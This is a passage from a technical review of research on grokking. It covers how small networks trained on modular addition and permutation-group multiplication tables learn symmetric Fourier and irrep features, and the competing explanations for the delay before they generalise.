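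Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the number of neurons a circuit needs. The smallest set of vectors that the product irrep permutes has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Ranking all the irreps by the size of their smallest set gives the same order as their frequency in the 50 networks, but ranking them by dimension does not. This is suggestive, but they did not vary the networks' width to see whether the frequencies would change.

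There is also a theoretical reason for a network to learn more than one irrep. Tian proved that once the hidden layer has learned some irreps, the gradient changes so that the energy function has local maxima only in the missing ones. This proof assumes a squared-error loss, which stays above zero until the network has learned every irrep. Cross-entropy can become very small with one faithful irrep, which may be why most of the S₅ networks learned only two.

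The order of learning agrees only partly with the theory. The 50 networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, as both the energy and Marchetti and colleagues' formula predict, but did not learn the others strictly in order of dimension. The timing fits the theory poorly. In the main network, the sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000, which is 200 times as long. For aligned neurons that start at the same small size, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the square root of the energy, so the standard irrep should take only about twice as long as the sign irrep. Jeong and colleagues attribute delays of this kind to a search for the right subspace.

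These studies therefore support the predicted final features much more strongly than the predicted saddles. Stander and colleagues followed one neuron as its weights became constant on cosets between steps 100,000 and 130,000, and Chughtai and colleagues describe a run that generalised in two phases as it learned different irreps. But none of the three studies measured gradients or curvature during training. A plateau in the training loss would also be hard to find in the main S₅ network, which had fitted its training data long before the standard irrep appeared.

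The stop after the sign irrep would be easier to identify when training on the full table. Its symmetries include all relabellings by even permutations, and the cross-entropy loss there would be close to ln 60 ≈ 4.09, down from ln 120 ≈ 4.79 at the start. With squared error, the drop would be almost invisible, because learning the sign irrep removes less than 1 per cent of the initial loss, compared with 13 per cent for the standard irrep.

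## Modular addition with part of the table missing

The theory of single-frequency neurons assumes training on the full table, which leaves no entries for testing. Grokking can appear only when researchers hold back some entries, and holding back a random set removes the relabelling symmetry. The plateau in grokking also differs from plateaus near saddle points, because the training loss is already almost zero and only the test accuracy stays flat.

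### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the tables of about a dozen operations, including modular arithmetic and the product of permutations in S₅. Every number or permutation was a separate symbol, so the networks could learn its properties only from the table entries they saw.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took almost 1,000,000 to become nearly perfect. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Division modulo 97 is closely related to modular addition because all the nonzero numbers are powers of a single number, so dividing them amounts to subtracting exponents modulo 96.

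The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. For S₅, when the training set was 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent makes generalisation take five to eight times longer, although the time needed to fit the training data hardly changes. With much larger training sets, there is little delay.

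Weight decay had the largest effect of the training choices tested. It more than halved the data needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, compared with most of the alternatives. But the division run grokked without weight decay, so weight decay can't be necessary for grokking.

Networks never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which they only memorised even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. This operation has far fewer obvious relabelling symmetries than addition, but it is also more complicated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry.

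### What the split does to the symmetry

When p is prime, a non-trivial relabelling can preserve the training set only if the set consists of complete cycles of p entries, so its size must be a multiple of p. In one of Tian's main experiments, with p = 71, the training set had 2,016 of the table's 5,041 entries. Since 2,016 is not a multiple of 71, no non-trivial relabelling could have preserved a training set of that size.

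Symmetric criticality for the relabellings therefore no longer applies exactly. The weight symmetries still hold, so the saddles with duplicated or zero units remain. The relabelling symmetry also holds on average: a random split is equally likely to keep any entry, so the loss averaged over all possible splits is symmetric. The loss for one large training set is close to that average, which is why networks trained on part of the table can still learn the Fourier features predicted for the whole table.

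So full-table results can help explain which features appear, but not the delay. A theory of the delay also has to explain why a network keeps changing after it fits its training data, and why it changes so slowly.

### Fitting the data with random features

Tian divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages. In the first, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point while the output layer learns to fit the data. Let F be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per training entry and one column per neuron, and let V be the output weights. The matrix Ỹ again holds the correct answers, and both F and Ỹ have had their column averages subtracted. With the squared error, the signal that reaches the hidden activations is

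G = (Ỹ − FV)Vᵀ,

the remaining error times the output weights. Without weight decay, a wide network can reduce the error to zero using random features alone. G is then zero too, and the hidden layer stops learning.

Weight decay prevents the output layer from fitting the data perfectly. If its strength is γ, the best output weights leave an error of γ(FFᵀ + γI)⁻¹Ỹ. In a wide random layer, the activations for different training entries are almost uncorrelated, so FFᵀ is roughly a multiple cI of the identity, where c grows with the number of neurons. Substituting this gives

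G ≈ γ/(c + γ)² · ỸỸᵀF.

Tian's formula has the same form with a slightly different constant. The matrix ỸỸᵀF also makes each neuron climb its own energy function at the start of training, when the output weights are small. Weight decay thus restores this signal after the network has fitted the data, though at a strength roughly proportional to γ when γ is small. The signal also weakens as the network gets wider and disappears in the limit of infinite width.

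Tian tested this with p = 71 and 2,048 hidden neurons, training on 40 per cent of the table. The networks grokked with weight decay 0.0002 but not with weight decay 0. Weight decay also made G larger from around epoch 100. The output weights changed before the hidden weights, as the theory predicts. FFᵀ stayed diagonal to within about 8 per cent during training.

Between memorising the training data and generalising, the network is therefore close to a global minimum of the training loss, not a saddle. Without weight decay, this minimum is a critical point where training can stop permanently. With weight decay, the total loss still has a gentle slope there, and training moves down it towards better features.

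A second experiment started training with the output weights at exactly zero, so that the early signal to the hidden layer contained no random part. This sped up feature learning for p = 41, 89 and 127. In deeper networks, learning was up to ten times faster, for example taking 100 epochs instead of 1,000. Part of the delay in ordinary training therefore comes from noise in the random output weights.

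In the second stage, each neuron climbs the energy function independently. The third stage begins when the neurons' features are no longer random and start to affect one another. Tian proved that neurons with similar activations then push each other apart, while the remaining error directs neurons towards irreps the network still lacks. These interactions help because neurons that learn independently often learn the same features. For p = 71 there are 35 frequencies, and if each neuron learned one at random with equal probability, it would take about 145 neurons on average to cover them all.

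The theory doesn't predict how long any stage lasts. If the hidden layer learns at a speed proportional to γ, halving the weight decay should roughly double the delay. Tian cites earlier experiments in which the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay. Other theories of grokking predict the same relation.

### How many entries preserve the features

The second stage leads to generalisation only if the energy function still has its single-irrep maxima when entries are missing. Tian proved that it does, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number n of randomly chosen training entries satisfies

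n ≥ C d² M ln(M/δ),

where M is the number of group elements (p for modular addition), d is the dimension of the irrep and C is a constant. The theorem is for the squared activation.

The proof starts at a maximum of the full-table energy, where all of a neuron's weight lies in one irrep. Moving a small share ε of that weight to another irrep lowers the energy by an amount proportional to ε/d, so the slope is proportional to 1/d. Deleting random entries changes this slope by at most about √(ln(M/δ)/m) in the same units, where m = n/M is the average number of training entries per answer. The point remains a maximum if this change is smaller than 1/d, which requires m to be larger than a constant times d² ln(M/δ).

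For modular addition, d is 1, so each answer needs about ln M examples, and the fraction of the table required falls like M⁻¹ ln M. In S₅, the bound for the four-dimensional standard irrep is 16 times the bound for the sign irrep. The theorem gives a sufficient number of entries but no value for C, so it predicts how the requirement scales but not the fraction needed for a particular group.

Tian compared this scaling with experiments on cyclic groups of prime and composite order and on products of cyclic groups, using 2,048 hidden neurons and 20 random seeds. Test accuracy rose from near 0 to near 1 around a boundary that closely followed the M⁻¹ ln M curve, moving to smaller fractions as M grew.

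### When memorising neurons have higher energy

The theorem guarantees that the generalising maxima still exist, but not that they remain the highest points of the energy function. A calculation with the squared activation shows that they often do not. A neuron whose only nonzero weight is u₀ = 1 is active exactly when the first input, a, is 0. On the full table its energy is zero, because every answer occurs once among the entries with a = 0. If the training set contains a random fraction f of the table, only some answers occur among those entries, and the neuron's energy rises to about ½f(1 − f)M, while the energy of a single-frequency neuron falls from M/4 to about f²M/4.

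| Modulus M | Fraction f | Single-frequency neuron | Neuron for one input value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 100% | 17.8 | 0 |
| 71 | 40% | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 127 | 20% | 1.3 | 10.2 |

The neuron for one input value has the higher energy whenever f is below two thirds. The split leaves some answers out of each row, so one input alone carries information about the answer. The neuron exploits this correlation, which is useless for predicting the held-out entries.

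The networks with p = 71 and 40 per cent of the table did grok, so higher memorising peaks do not by themselves prevent generalisation. The outcome depends on which peak a neuron reaches from its starting point. This fits Tian's experiment with p = 127 and 20 per cent of the table, in which the Adam optimiser led to Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but to memorising solutions with much higher energy at 0.005. Tian's explanation is that small steps keep a neuron on the slope of a generalising peak, while large steps can carry it towards a higher one. Tian also expects that, when data are scarce, very long training can move the weights from generalising to memorising solutions.

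Tian also constructed a case in which memorisation is the only maximum. All the training pairs have the same answer, and some appear more often than others. The best neuron puts all its weight on the most frequent pair if the activation is squared, but spreads its weight over all the pairs in proportion to their frequency if it is ReLU. This case has limited relevance to grokking, since a random split of a large table almost always contains every answer. The proof also omits the centring of the answers, which would make the energy zero for all weights because the answers are identical.

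### Progress before the test accuracy rises

The test accuracy does not show whether the network is improving during the plateau. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked for that improvement inside a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the table for p = 113. They used the AdamW optimiser with weight decay 1. The finished network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and they used these to define two measures that they could calculate at any point in training:

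- The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the network's scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It measures how well the generalising part works alone.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the five frequencies and keeping everything else. It measures how well the network can do without the generalising part.

These measures, together with the total squared weight, divide training into three phases:

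| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays low while the excluded loss rises, so the network is shifting from memorised answers to answers computed from the five frequencies, even on examples it already gets right. The total squared weight falls at the same time, which suggests weight decay drives the shift. The test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers to unseen entries.

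This is strong evidence that the generalising features grow gradually, long before the test accuracy rises. But the measures depend on frequencies identified in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually derive a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the drop will come.

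He and colleagues made similar measurements on a two-layer ReLU network trained on modular addition, with p = 23, 75 per cent of the table and weight decay 2. The network uses the same incoming weights for both inputs, so it always gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. This leads it to memorise the training entries in an unusual order. By about step 1,000 it had learned the entries whose mirror image was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training entries had fallen to zero. Mirrored pairs contribute twice to the gradient, which may be why the network learns them first.

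Once the network had memorised the remaining training entries, its test accuracy was about 70 per cent. About 72 per cent of the test entries have their mirror image in the training set, and the network got all the others wrong, so it had not generalised.

The network generalised to the other entries in two phases. In the first, the weights kept growing, which reduced the training loss, while weight decay pruned each neuron's weaker frequencies and test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated. The weights then shrank, and test accuracy slowly approached 100 per cent.

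In all three accounts, weight decay drives the late part of training, but the accounts differ on what happens during memorisation. In Tian's theory, the hidden layer is still almost random when the network has fitted its data. In He and colleagues' network, most of the neurons shown had a dominant frequency by then, mixed with smaller amounts of the others, so the network memorised with an impure version of its final features. He and colleagues trained on much more of the table than Tian or Nanda and colleagues did, which may explain the difference. They observed these phases in experiments, but their theorems about competing frequencies cover only the full table.

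### Causes of the delay that need no symmetry

Several explanations of the delay do not use the group structure. For example, Tian describes Kumar and colleagues as attributing grokking to a late move from lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its features hardly change, to feature learning. Tian's first two stages are a detailed version of this idea for group tasks. The general idea explains why the network improves late, but symmetry is needed to explain what it then learns and why lazy training fails on modular addition, where methods with fixed features need a constant fraction of the whole table.

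Varma and colleagues propose another explanation, based on efficiency, in which a network quickly learns a memorising circuit and slowly learns a generalising circuit that produces equally high scores with smaller weights. Weight decay gradually shifts the network to the more efficient circuit. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the generalising circuit needs the same weights for any number of examples, so there should be a critical training-set size below which memorisation is more efficient.

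*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this account led to two new predictions, which experiments confirmed. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a smaller data set. The other is semi-grokking, in which a network trained on a data set near the critical size generalises late and only partly. These results support the efficiency account but do not rule out Tian's, because removing data also changes the peaks of the energy function. Measuring whether the switch happens when the weight costs of the circuits cross or when the generalising peaks disappear could distinguish the two accounts.

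*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, the training loss is typically L-shaped and low for all large weights, while the test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data almost at once, but it generalises only after weight decay has brought the weights down to that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. These interventions are strong evidence that weight size can control the delay.

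If weights shrink freely under weight decay, the time they take to shrink by a given factor is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. Tian's theory predicts the same relation, so observing it does not show which explanation is right. However, free shrinking alone can't explain what happened in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. With their settings, weight decay alone would reduce the weights by a factor of e every 1,000 epochs, or about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The training loss must have kept the weights from collapsing while the network reorganised them.

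Numerical error may also explain why some networks never generalise without weight decay. The cross-entropy loss becomes very small when the right answer's score is far ahead of the others. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 17 is enough for the computer to round a competitor's contribution to zero, and the gradient that raises the right answer's score then becomes exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials used to calculate probabilities with a function that grows more slowly. In Tian's reading, this works because the network overfits less quickly and the hidden layer keeps receiving a useful signal. Rounding is a less likely cause with squared-error loss, which Tian's analysis uses, because the target scores are finite.

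Grokking occurs in models other than neural networks, which is the clearest evidence that it does not require a symmetric network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no hidden units to swap, and in Gaussian processes, which predict new values from their similarity to known ones. They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding input dimensions that contained irrelevant information. They suggest that grokking can occur in any model whose training is guided by both error and complexity.

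Weight decay is not the only way to provide such guidance. Nanda and colleagues' transformers grokked only with some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' transformer grokked without any. Tian therefore treats weight decay as sufficient for feature learning but not necessary, since a large initial learning rate or slower fitting of the training data can also give the hidden layer enough signal before the error disappears.

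### Is the transition sharp?

Researchers often compare grokking to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water. A steep curve from one network is weak evidence of a phase transition, because a gradual change can also look steep. Physicists instead check whether the change becomes steeper without limit as the system grows, which happens in a true transition but not in a smooth crossover.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to modular addition, with the modulus p as the size. They trained the same two-layer transformer with 50 random seeds for each combination of p and training fraction, first for 13 primes from 53 to 251 and then for six primes from 149 to 397. For each trained network, they measured how strongly the variation in its hidden activations on held-out inputs was concentrated in five directions. Networks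 that generalise are expected to score high because they use a few Fourier waves.

They then calculated a statistic of these scores across seeds that should be the same for every p at a true transition. The curves for different p crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.42 in the second. The largest variance between seeds also kept growing with p. A model in which this variance grows as a power of p fitted better than one in which it levels off. The two models differed by 11.4 points in the first set and 16.8 in the second on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence.

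This supports a sharp transition as the training fraction changes, but the primes span less than a factor of ten, and Bi and colleagues tested only one formula for a smooth crossover. They could not determine whether the transition is continuous or two distinct states coexist at the boundary. The result describes the network at the end of training, so it is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the generalising features grow gradually during training.

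The location of the boundary is harder to reconcile with Tian's results. Bi and colleagues found no significant change in the critical fraction as p increased, whereas M⁻¹ ln M falls by a factor of five from p = 53 to p = 397. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because their networks, optimiser settings and measurements differ. Bi and colleagues also stopped training after at most 40,000 steps. Smaller training sets delay generalisation, so some networks below their boundary might have generalised with more training. Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalised from 30 per cent of the table for p = 113, so transformers do not always need a fraction near 0.4.

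## Does the search for symmetric features set the grokking delay?

A network's generalising features can grow throughout the grokking delay without determining how long it lasts. To test whether they determine its length, researchers need to know the features before training and then move the network closer to them or further away. For group tasks, Jeong and colleagues calculated the features from the multiplication table alone. They propose that the delay is the time a network takes to find a particular subspace for its embeddings, and that the network generalises once its embeddings are close enough to that subspace.

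### Computing the target from the symmetry

The main task is to learn the multiplication table of S₅. A random 40 per cent of the table's 14,400 entries are used for training and the other 8,640 for testing. The network has a separate embedding for each input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and an output layer. It trains on all the training entries at every step, using AdamW with weight decay.

Each column of an embedding matrix is a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation. The regular representation splits the space of such lists into one part for each irrep. An irrep of dimension d takes up d² dimensions, which for S₅ gives 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. The projector onto the part for irrep ρ is

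P_ρ = (d/|G|) Σ_g χ_ρ(g)* R(g),

where R(g) is the permutation matrix for multiplication by g, χ_ρ(g) is the character of g, and the star denotes the complex conjugate. Everything in this formula comes from the multiplication table.

Left and right multiplication relabel the group elements without changing the task, so both should map a suitable subspace to itself. Jeong and colleagues proved that the only such subspaces are sums of complete irrep parts, with complex irreps included together with their conjugates. For S₅ this leaves 2⁷ = 128 candidates. To solve the task, the chosen irreps must also be faithful. The two smallest faithful choices are the standard irrep and its product with the sign, each taking up 16 dimensions. Jeong and colleagues call a subspace of this kind a "right subspace".

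The theorem is about the task, not training. The training loss lacks these symmetries because entries are missing, so gradient descent could end up elsewhere. A right subspace also differs from the fixed subspaces of symmetric criticality because relabelling moves the embeddings within it instead of leaving them unchanged. Symmetry alone therefore does not make any point in it critical.

### Starting in the right subspace

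All 20 ordinary runs had fitted their training data by step 390, but the median run took 64,050 steps to reach 95 per cent test accuracy (range 27,600 to 160,500). When Jeong and colleagues projected the embeddings onto the right subspace at every step, the median fell to 150 steps and the delay disappeared. The restricted network still generalised without weight decay. Networks whose embeddings were projected only once, at the start, generalised almost as quickly, after 240 to 270 steps.

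The controls suggest that the restriction did not help merely by leaving less room for memorising, with 16 dimensions instead of 120. Networks restricted to a random 16-dimensional subspace never fitted their training data, and low-rank embeddings with learned directions were no faster than ordinary ones. Networks restricted to half of an irrep's part never generalised. This agrees with the matrix-multiplication account, in which the score tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹) uses every entry of the matrices.

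The best control changes only the starting point and leaves training unrestricted. The alignment α is the share of the embeddings' squared length that lies in the right subspace, which is 16/120 = 0.133 for a random start. Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings to raise α without changing their lengths. The delay shrank as the starting α rose. Rotating the embeddings by the same amounts towards a random 16-dimensional subspace had no detectable effect. The delay therefore depends on which subspace the embeddings are concentrated in, not just on how concentrated they are.

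Starting in the right subspace also removed the delay for twelve groups with up to 720 elements and for transformers with one to twelve layers. With small batches, or with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, ordinary networks memorised and generalised almost together, so there was no delay to remove. Starting in the right subspace still brought generalisation 74 and 22 times sooner, respectively. Measured in epochs, small batches made the search about 40 times faster and memorisation about three times slower. Whether a network groks therefore depends on the speed of both the search and memorisation.

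### Removing the faithful irreps

Jeong and colleagues also did the reverse and confined the embeddings to irreps that are not faithful. Let K be the set of elements that all of these irreps map to the identity matrix. The elements of each coset of K share the same embedding, so the network receives only the coset of each input. For a given pair of input cosets, the correct answers are spread evenly over the |K| elements of a third coset, so no network can be right on more than 1/|K| of the full table. If only the trivial and sign irreps remain, K consists of the 60 even permutations and the limit is 1/60.

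They compared such ceilings with training in 163 configurations, which covered many groups and four tasks, including multiplication and conjugation, where the answer is aba⁻¹. The final accuracies differed from the calculated ceilings by 3 per cent of their value on average and never by more than a fifth. In some S₅ runs they also projected the output weights, which let them predict the number of correct test answers exactly from the split. In all ten runs, the networks got 149 of the 8,640 test entries right with the sign irrep and 75 without it.

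These ceilings follow from missing information, so they hold for any network, however it trains. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment confirms their calculation but is not evidence that the delay is a search for symmetric features.

Projecting the embeddings and output weights onto the trivial and sign irreps creates an unusual opportunity to study symmetric critical points, because the projected weights lie in the subspace fixed by relabellings by even permutations. If the network trained on the full table, the best weights in that subspace would be a critical point of the unrestricted loss. One could then remove the projection and observe how the network leaves the subspace. But with 60 per cent of the table missing, the gradient generally points out of the subspace, and only the projection keeps the network there.

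### What ordinary runs do during the delay

Jeong and colleagues followed the 20 ordinary runs by splitting the network's scores into a part with group structure and a remainder, which initially reproduced the memorised answers. At step 10,000, the sign irrep made up 96 per cent of the group-structured part, although that irrep alone cannot raise accuracy above 1/60. A four-dimensional irrep then grew while the sign irrep stayed about the same size. In the median run, the four-dimensional irrep overtook the sign irrep late in the delay. The remainder's accuracy then fell to zero, and after that the test accuracy finished rising.

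The two four-dimensional irreps are equally suitable in theory, but the standard irrep won in all 20 runs, whichever was stronger at the start. It also appears in the coset circuits that Stander, Wu and their colleagues found. When Jeong and colleagues gave the other irrep an initial alignment of 0.15, it won in three of ten runs, and at 0.18 it won in all ten. They do not know why the standard irrep is the default. Wu and colleagues' explanation, that its circuit needs 25 neurons instead of 100, is consistent with these results but untested.

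The early dominance of the sign irrep agrees with Tian's energy function, whose maxima on the full table are 15 for the sign irrep and 3.75 for the standard one. These energies suggest that the standard irrep should take twice as long to appear as the sign irrep, but it took longer than that, as in Chughtai and colleagues' main network. The sign irrep already dominated by step 10,000, while the median network generalised at step 64,050.

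The missing entries may explain part of the discrepancy. With 40 per cent of the table, the energy maxima for the sign and standard irreps fall from 60 and 15 (after correcting Tian's formula) to about 9.6 and 2.4, while the energy of a memorising neuron that responds to only one value of one input rises from zero to about 14.4. From highest to lowest, these energies match the order in which the network memorises, learns the sign irrep, and then learns the standard irrep. This match is only suggestive, because the calculation assumes a squared activation and small output weights, and Jeong and colleagues did not measure the energies of their ReLU neurons.

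The embeddings moved towards the right subspace, but the networks could generalise without full alignment. Median alignment was 0.545 when the networks generalised and 0.905 at the end of training. In eight runs, alignment levelled off between 0.33 and 0.58, and those networks still generalised fully. An embedding can contain everything the solution needs and also a large component that the solution does not use.

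### Why early signs of structure are weak evidence

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 180 two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo three primes and on six finite groups. For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer and found the irrep that was strongest in this average. Sivasankar counted a network as synchronised once enough units had the same strongest irrep.

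On S₅, all 20 networks synchronised before they generalised, ten of them before they had memorised the training set. Across all tasks, though, synchronisation time correlated only weakly with grokking time (pooled rank correlation 0.18). Memorisation also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, by a wider average margin than synchronisation did. So anything that changes while a network fits its training data will look like an early sign of grokking.

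An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper, which Jeong and colleagues cite, described synchronisation as a causal precursor of grokking. Sivasankar has withdrawn this claim because the experiment behind it changed the weight decay and never manipulated synchronisation.

Measures of curvature have a similar problem. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), one such measure rose before test accuracy did in tasks where the network grokked, but it also rose 30- to 50-fold in two tasks where the network never generalised.

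Sivasankar's experiments support using the group to choose what to measure. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them adds their exponents. Listing the answers by exponent therefore turns the task's irreps into ordinary Fourier waves. In all 60 networks, the measure crossed its threshold earlier with the answers in this order than in numerical or random order. A network can thus seem to have learned nothing because the measurement uses the wrong coordinates. For non-commutative groups, Sivasankar's measure leaves out the one-dimensional irreps, so it could not have detected the sign irrep's long dominance in S₅.

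### Is the delay an escape from a saddle?

Jeong and colleagues tested whether alignment affects the delay or only accompanies it by rotating the embeddings of ordinary runs towards the right subspace during training. A rotation at step 5,000 shortened the delay in all five runs, by a median factor of 2.2. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened it by a factor of only 1.4. Restarting without a rotation reproduced the original run exactly. They did not try a rotation towards a random subspace in these tests, so disturbing the memorised solution might account for part of the effect, although the random rotations at the start of training make this less likely.

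The relation between initial alignment and delay allows a more specific test. Before seeing the data, Jeong and colleagues chose five candidate formulas, including a logarithmic one. The best fit for the grokking step τ was

τ = t₀ + C α₀^(−p),

where α₀ is the initial alignment, t₀ and C are constants, and p is about 3.2. When they fitted this formula only to the rotated runs, it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the ordinary ones, within 1.4 per cent of the actual 64,050. The four other formulas missed by at least 29 per cent. On the Akaike information criterion, the power law beat the nearest alternative by 30.2 points, even after they added a constant like t₀ to each alternative.

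The delay in escaping an ordinary saddle should be proportional to ln(α*/α₀) for some threshold α*. With a threshold of 0.545, doubling α₀ from 0.133 would roughly halve the delay. Under the fitted power law, doubling α₀ divides the part of the delay above t₀ by 2^3.2, or about nine. If alignment measures displacement from a saddle, these timings are evidence against an ordinary saddle. Jeong and colleagues did not measure the Hessian, so this is inferred from the length of the delay.

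A degenerate saddle does give a power law, but a much weaker one. The alignment is a share of squared length, so an initial weight of size ε gives an initial alignment α₀ proportional to ε². The 1/ε law for three small layers then becomes α₀^(−1/2). Rawal and DeWeese's formula would need eight or nine small layers to give an exponent of 3.2, and this network has three. Their theorem also excludes ReLU. A second set of seeds gave an exponent of 4.4, further still from the prediction.

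It is also doubtful that either law applies here. Both describe displacements that start very small, while α₀ can only range from 0.133 to 1. Both also make the remaining time depend only on the displacement, but alignment alone doesn't determine the remaining time here. When Jeong and colleagues rotated the embeddings during training until they were less aligned than a random start, the network reversed the change within 1,400 steps and generalised no later. Under the fitted law, halving the alignment should have made the delay many times longer.

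During the delay, these networks cannot have been near the most obvious saddle, where the network uses only the sign irrep, because the cross-entropy there is about 4.09 and they had already fitted their training data. They could still have been near a saddle of the total loss, including weight decay, where a memorised solution coexists with the sign irrep.

Another proposed explanation is that random noise has to carry the weights over a barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) predicts that the logarithm of the delay is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Jeong and colleagues found that the delay barely depended on noise. Increasing the noise power 100-fold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.10, and the networks also grokked when the gradient was exact. This is strong evidence against barrier crossing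 in their setting, but the delay could still come from a saddle, which gradient descent can leave without noise.

Weight decay had a larger effect. In two sweeps that varied noise and weight decay, the delay for networks that started at the random alignment ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, mostly because of weight decay. The delay's dependence on alignment hardly changed. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay that is logarithmic in the ratio of the weight norms before and after grokking. The rotations keep the initial norms fixed, so they do not test this formula directly, but they show that a network's initial norm is not enough to predict its delay.

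Identifying a saddle requires measuring the curvature of the loss during the delay. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports such a measurement for a plateau in a different task. In one example, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the network was near a saddle with only slight downward curvature. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a two-stage theory of training in which the network first overfits slightly and learns the hard features only later, when negative curvature emerges.

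*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) describes the grokking plateau in modular arithmetic as a slow escape from a saddle. The measured escape time was proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, and none of three runs without weight decay escaped. However, the Hessian in Yang's theory belongs to a separate clustering model fitted to the network's hidden activations. A negative eigenvalue of this Hessian shows that the clustering model can separate the activations into groups, but not that the network is near a saddle of its own training loss.

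### Supplying structure through the loss

One can also encourage useful features without restricting the embeddings. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. An extra term in the loss pulled together the hidden representations of examples in the same class and pushed the others apart. Howe varied only the definition of the classes. A follow-up study, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added two more definitions:

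| Examples in the same class | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |
| Equal a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Equal a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Only (a, b) and (b, a) | 15 of 15 |
| a and b in the same ranges of ten numbers | 1 of 15 |
| Random classes of matching size | 0 of 20 |

Classes based on a − b are wrong for addition, but a network can represent them with the same Fourier waves in its embeddings. It cannot easily represent ranges of numbers this way, and it can only memorise random classes. The results therefore support the idea that the type of feature matters. However, an extra task that requires unsuitable features can prevent grokking even if the search for suitable ones does not set the delay in ordinary training, so the bottom rows of the table are weaker evidence about that delay than the speed-ups are.

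Even the correct classes had mixed effects. At the strongest setting, the best run generalised after 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500, but two of ten did not generalise in time. Howe attributes these failures to the extra term, which made the weights two to three times larger. None of 15 ordinary networks generalised when their weights were made to grow in the same way without the extra term. With the extra term and the weight norm held at 45, all ten networks generalised, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed.

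The follow-up shows that much of this speed came from weight size. At the best norm, ordinary training with a fixed norm was as fast as training with the extra term. The correct classes mainly made training speed less sensitive to the choice of norm. Increasing the norm by 10 slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but slowed training with the extra term by a factor of only 1.22. A search for features is therefore compatible with a delay set by weight size.

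The correct classes also helped more when used earlier. Using them only during the first 2,000 epochs made training 2.7 times faster, compared with 2.1 times for the next 2,000 epochs. Early rotations were similarly more helpful in the S₅ experiments. Classes that pair (a, b) with (b, a) also gave a median speed-up of 2.7. They use only the fact that addition is commutative and don't directly reveal any answers.

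### Commutativity, associativity and weight symmetry

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, propose that networks generalise when they acquire the symmetries of their task. For modular addition, they measured how far a network's predictions violated two identities:

x + y = y + x (commutativity)

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z) (associativity).

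For each identity, they compared the network's probabilities for the possible answers on the two sides. Their main network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the table for p = 113. They used similar identities for other modular operations, for distances in graphs and for comparing people's attributes, with 20 runs per task. In each task, networks whose violation had fallen below a characteristic level usually had perfect test accuracy, while those above it did not, though the boundary was not completely sharp.

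Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a network that answers every question correctly must satisfy both identities, so its violation must be low by then. A low violation alone does not show that a network has learned addition, because a network that always gives the same answer also satisfies both identities. The measure is therefore informative only for networks that have fitted their training data.

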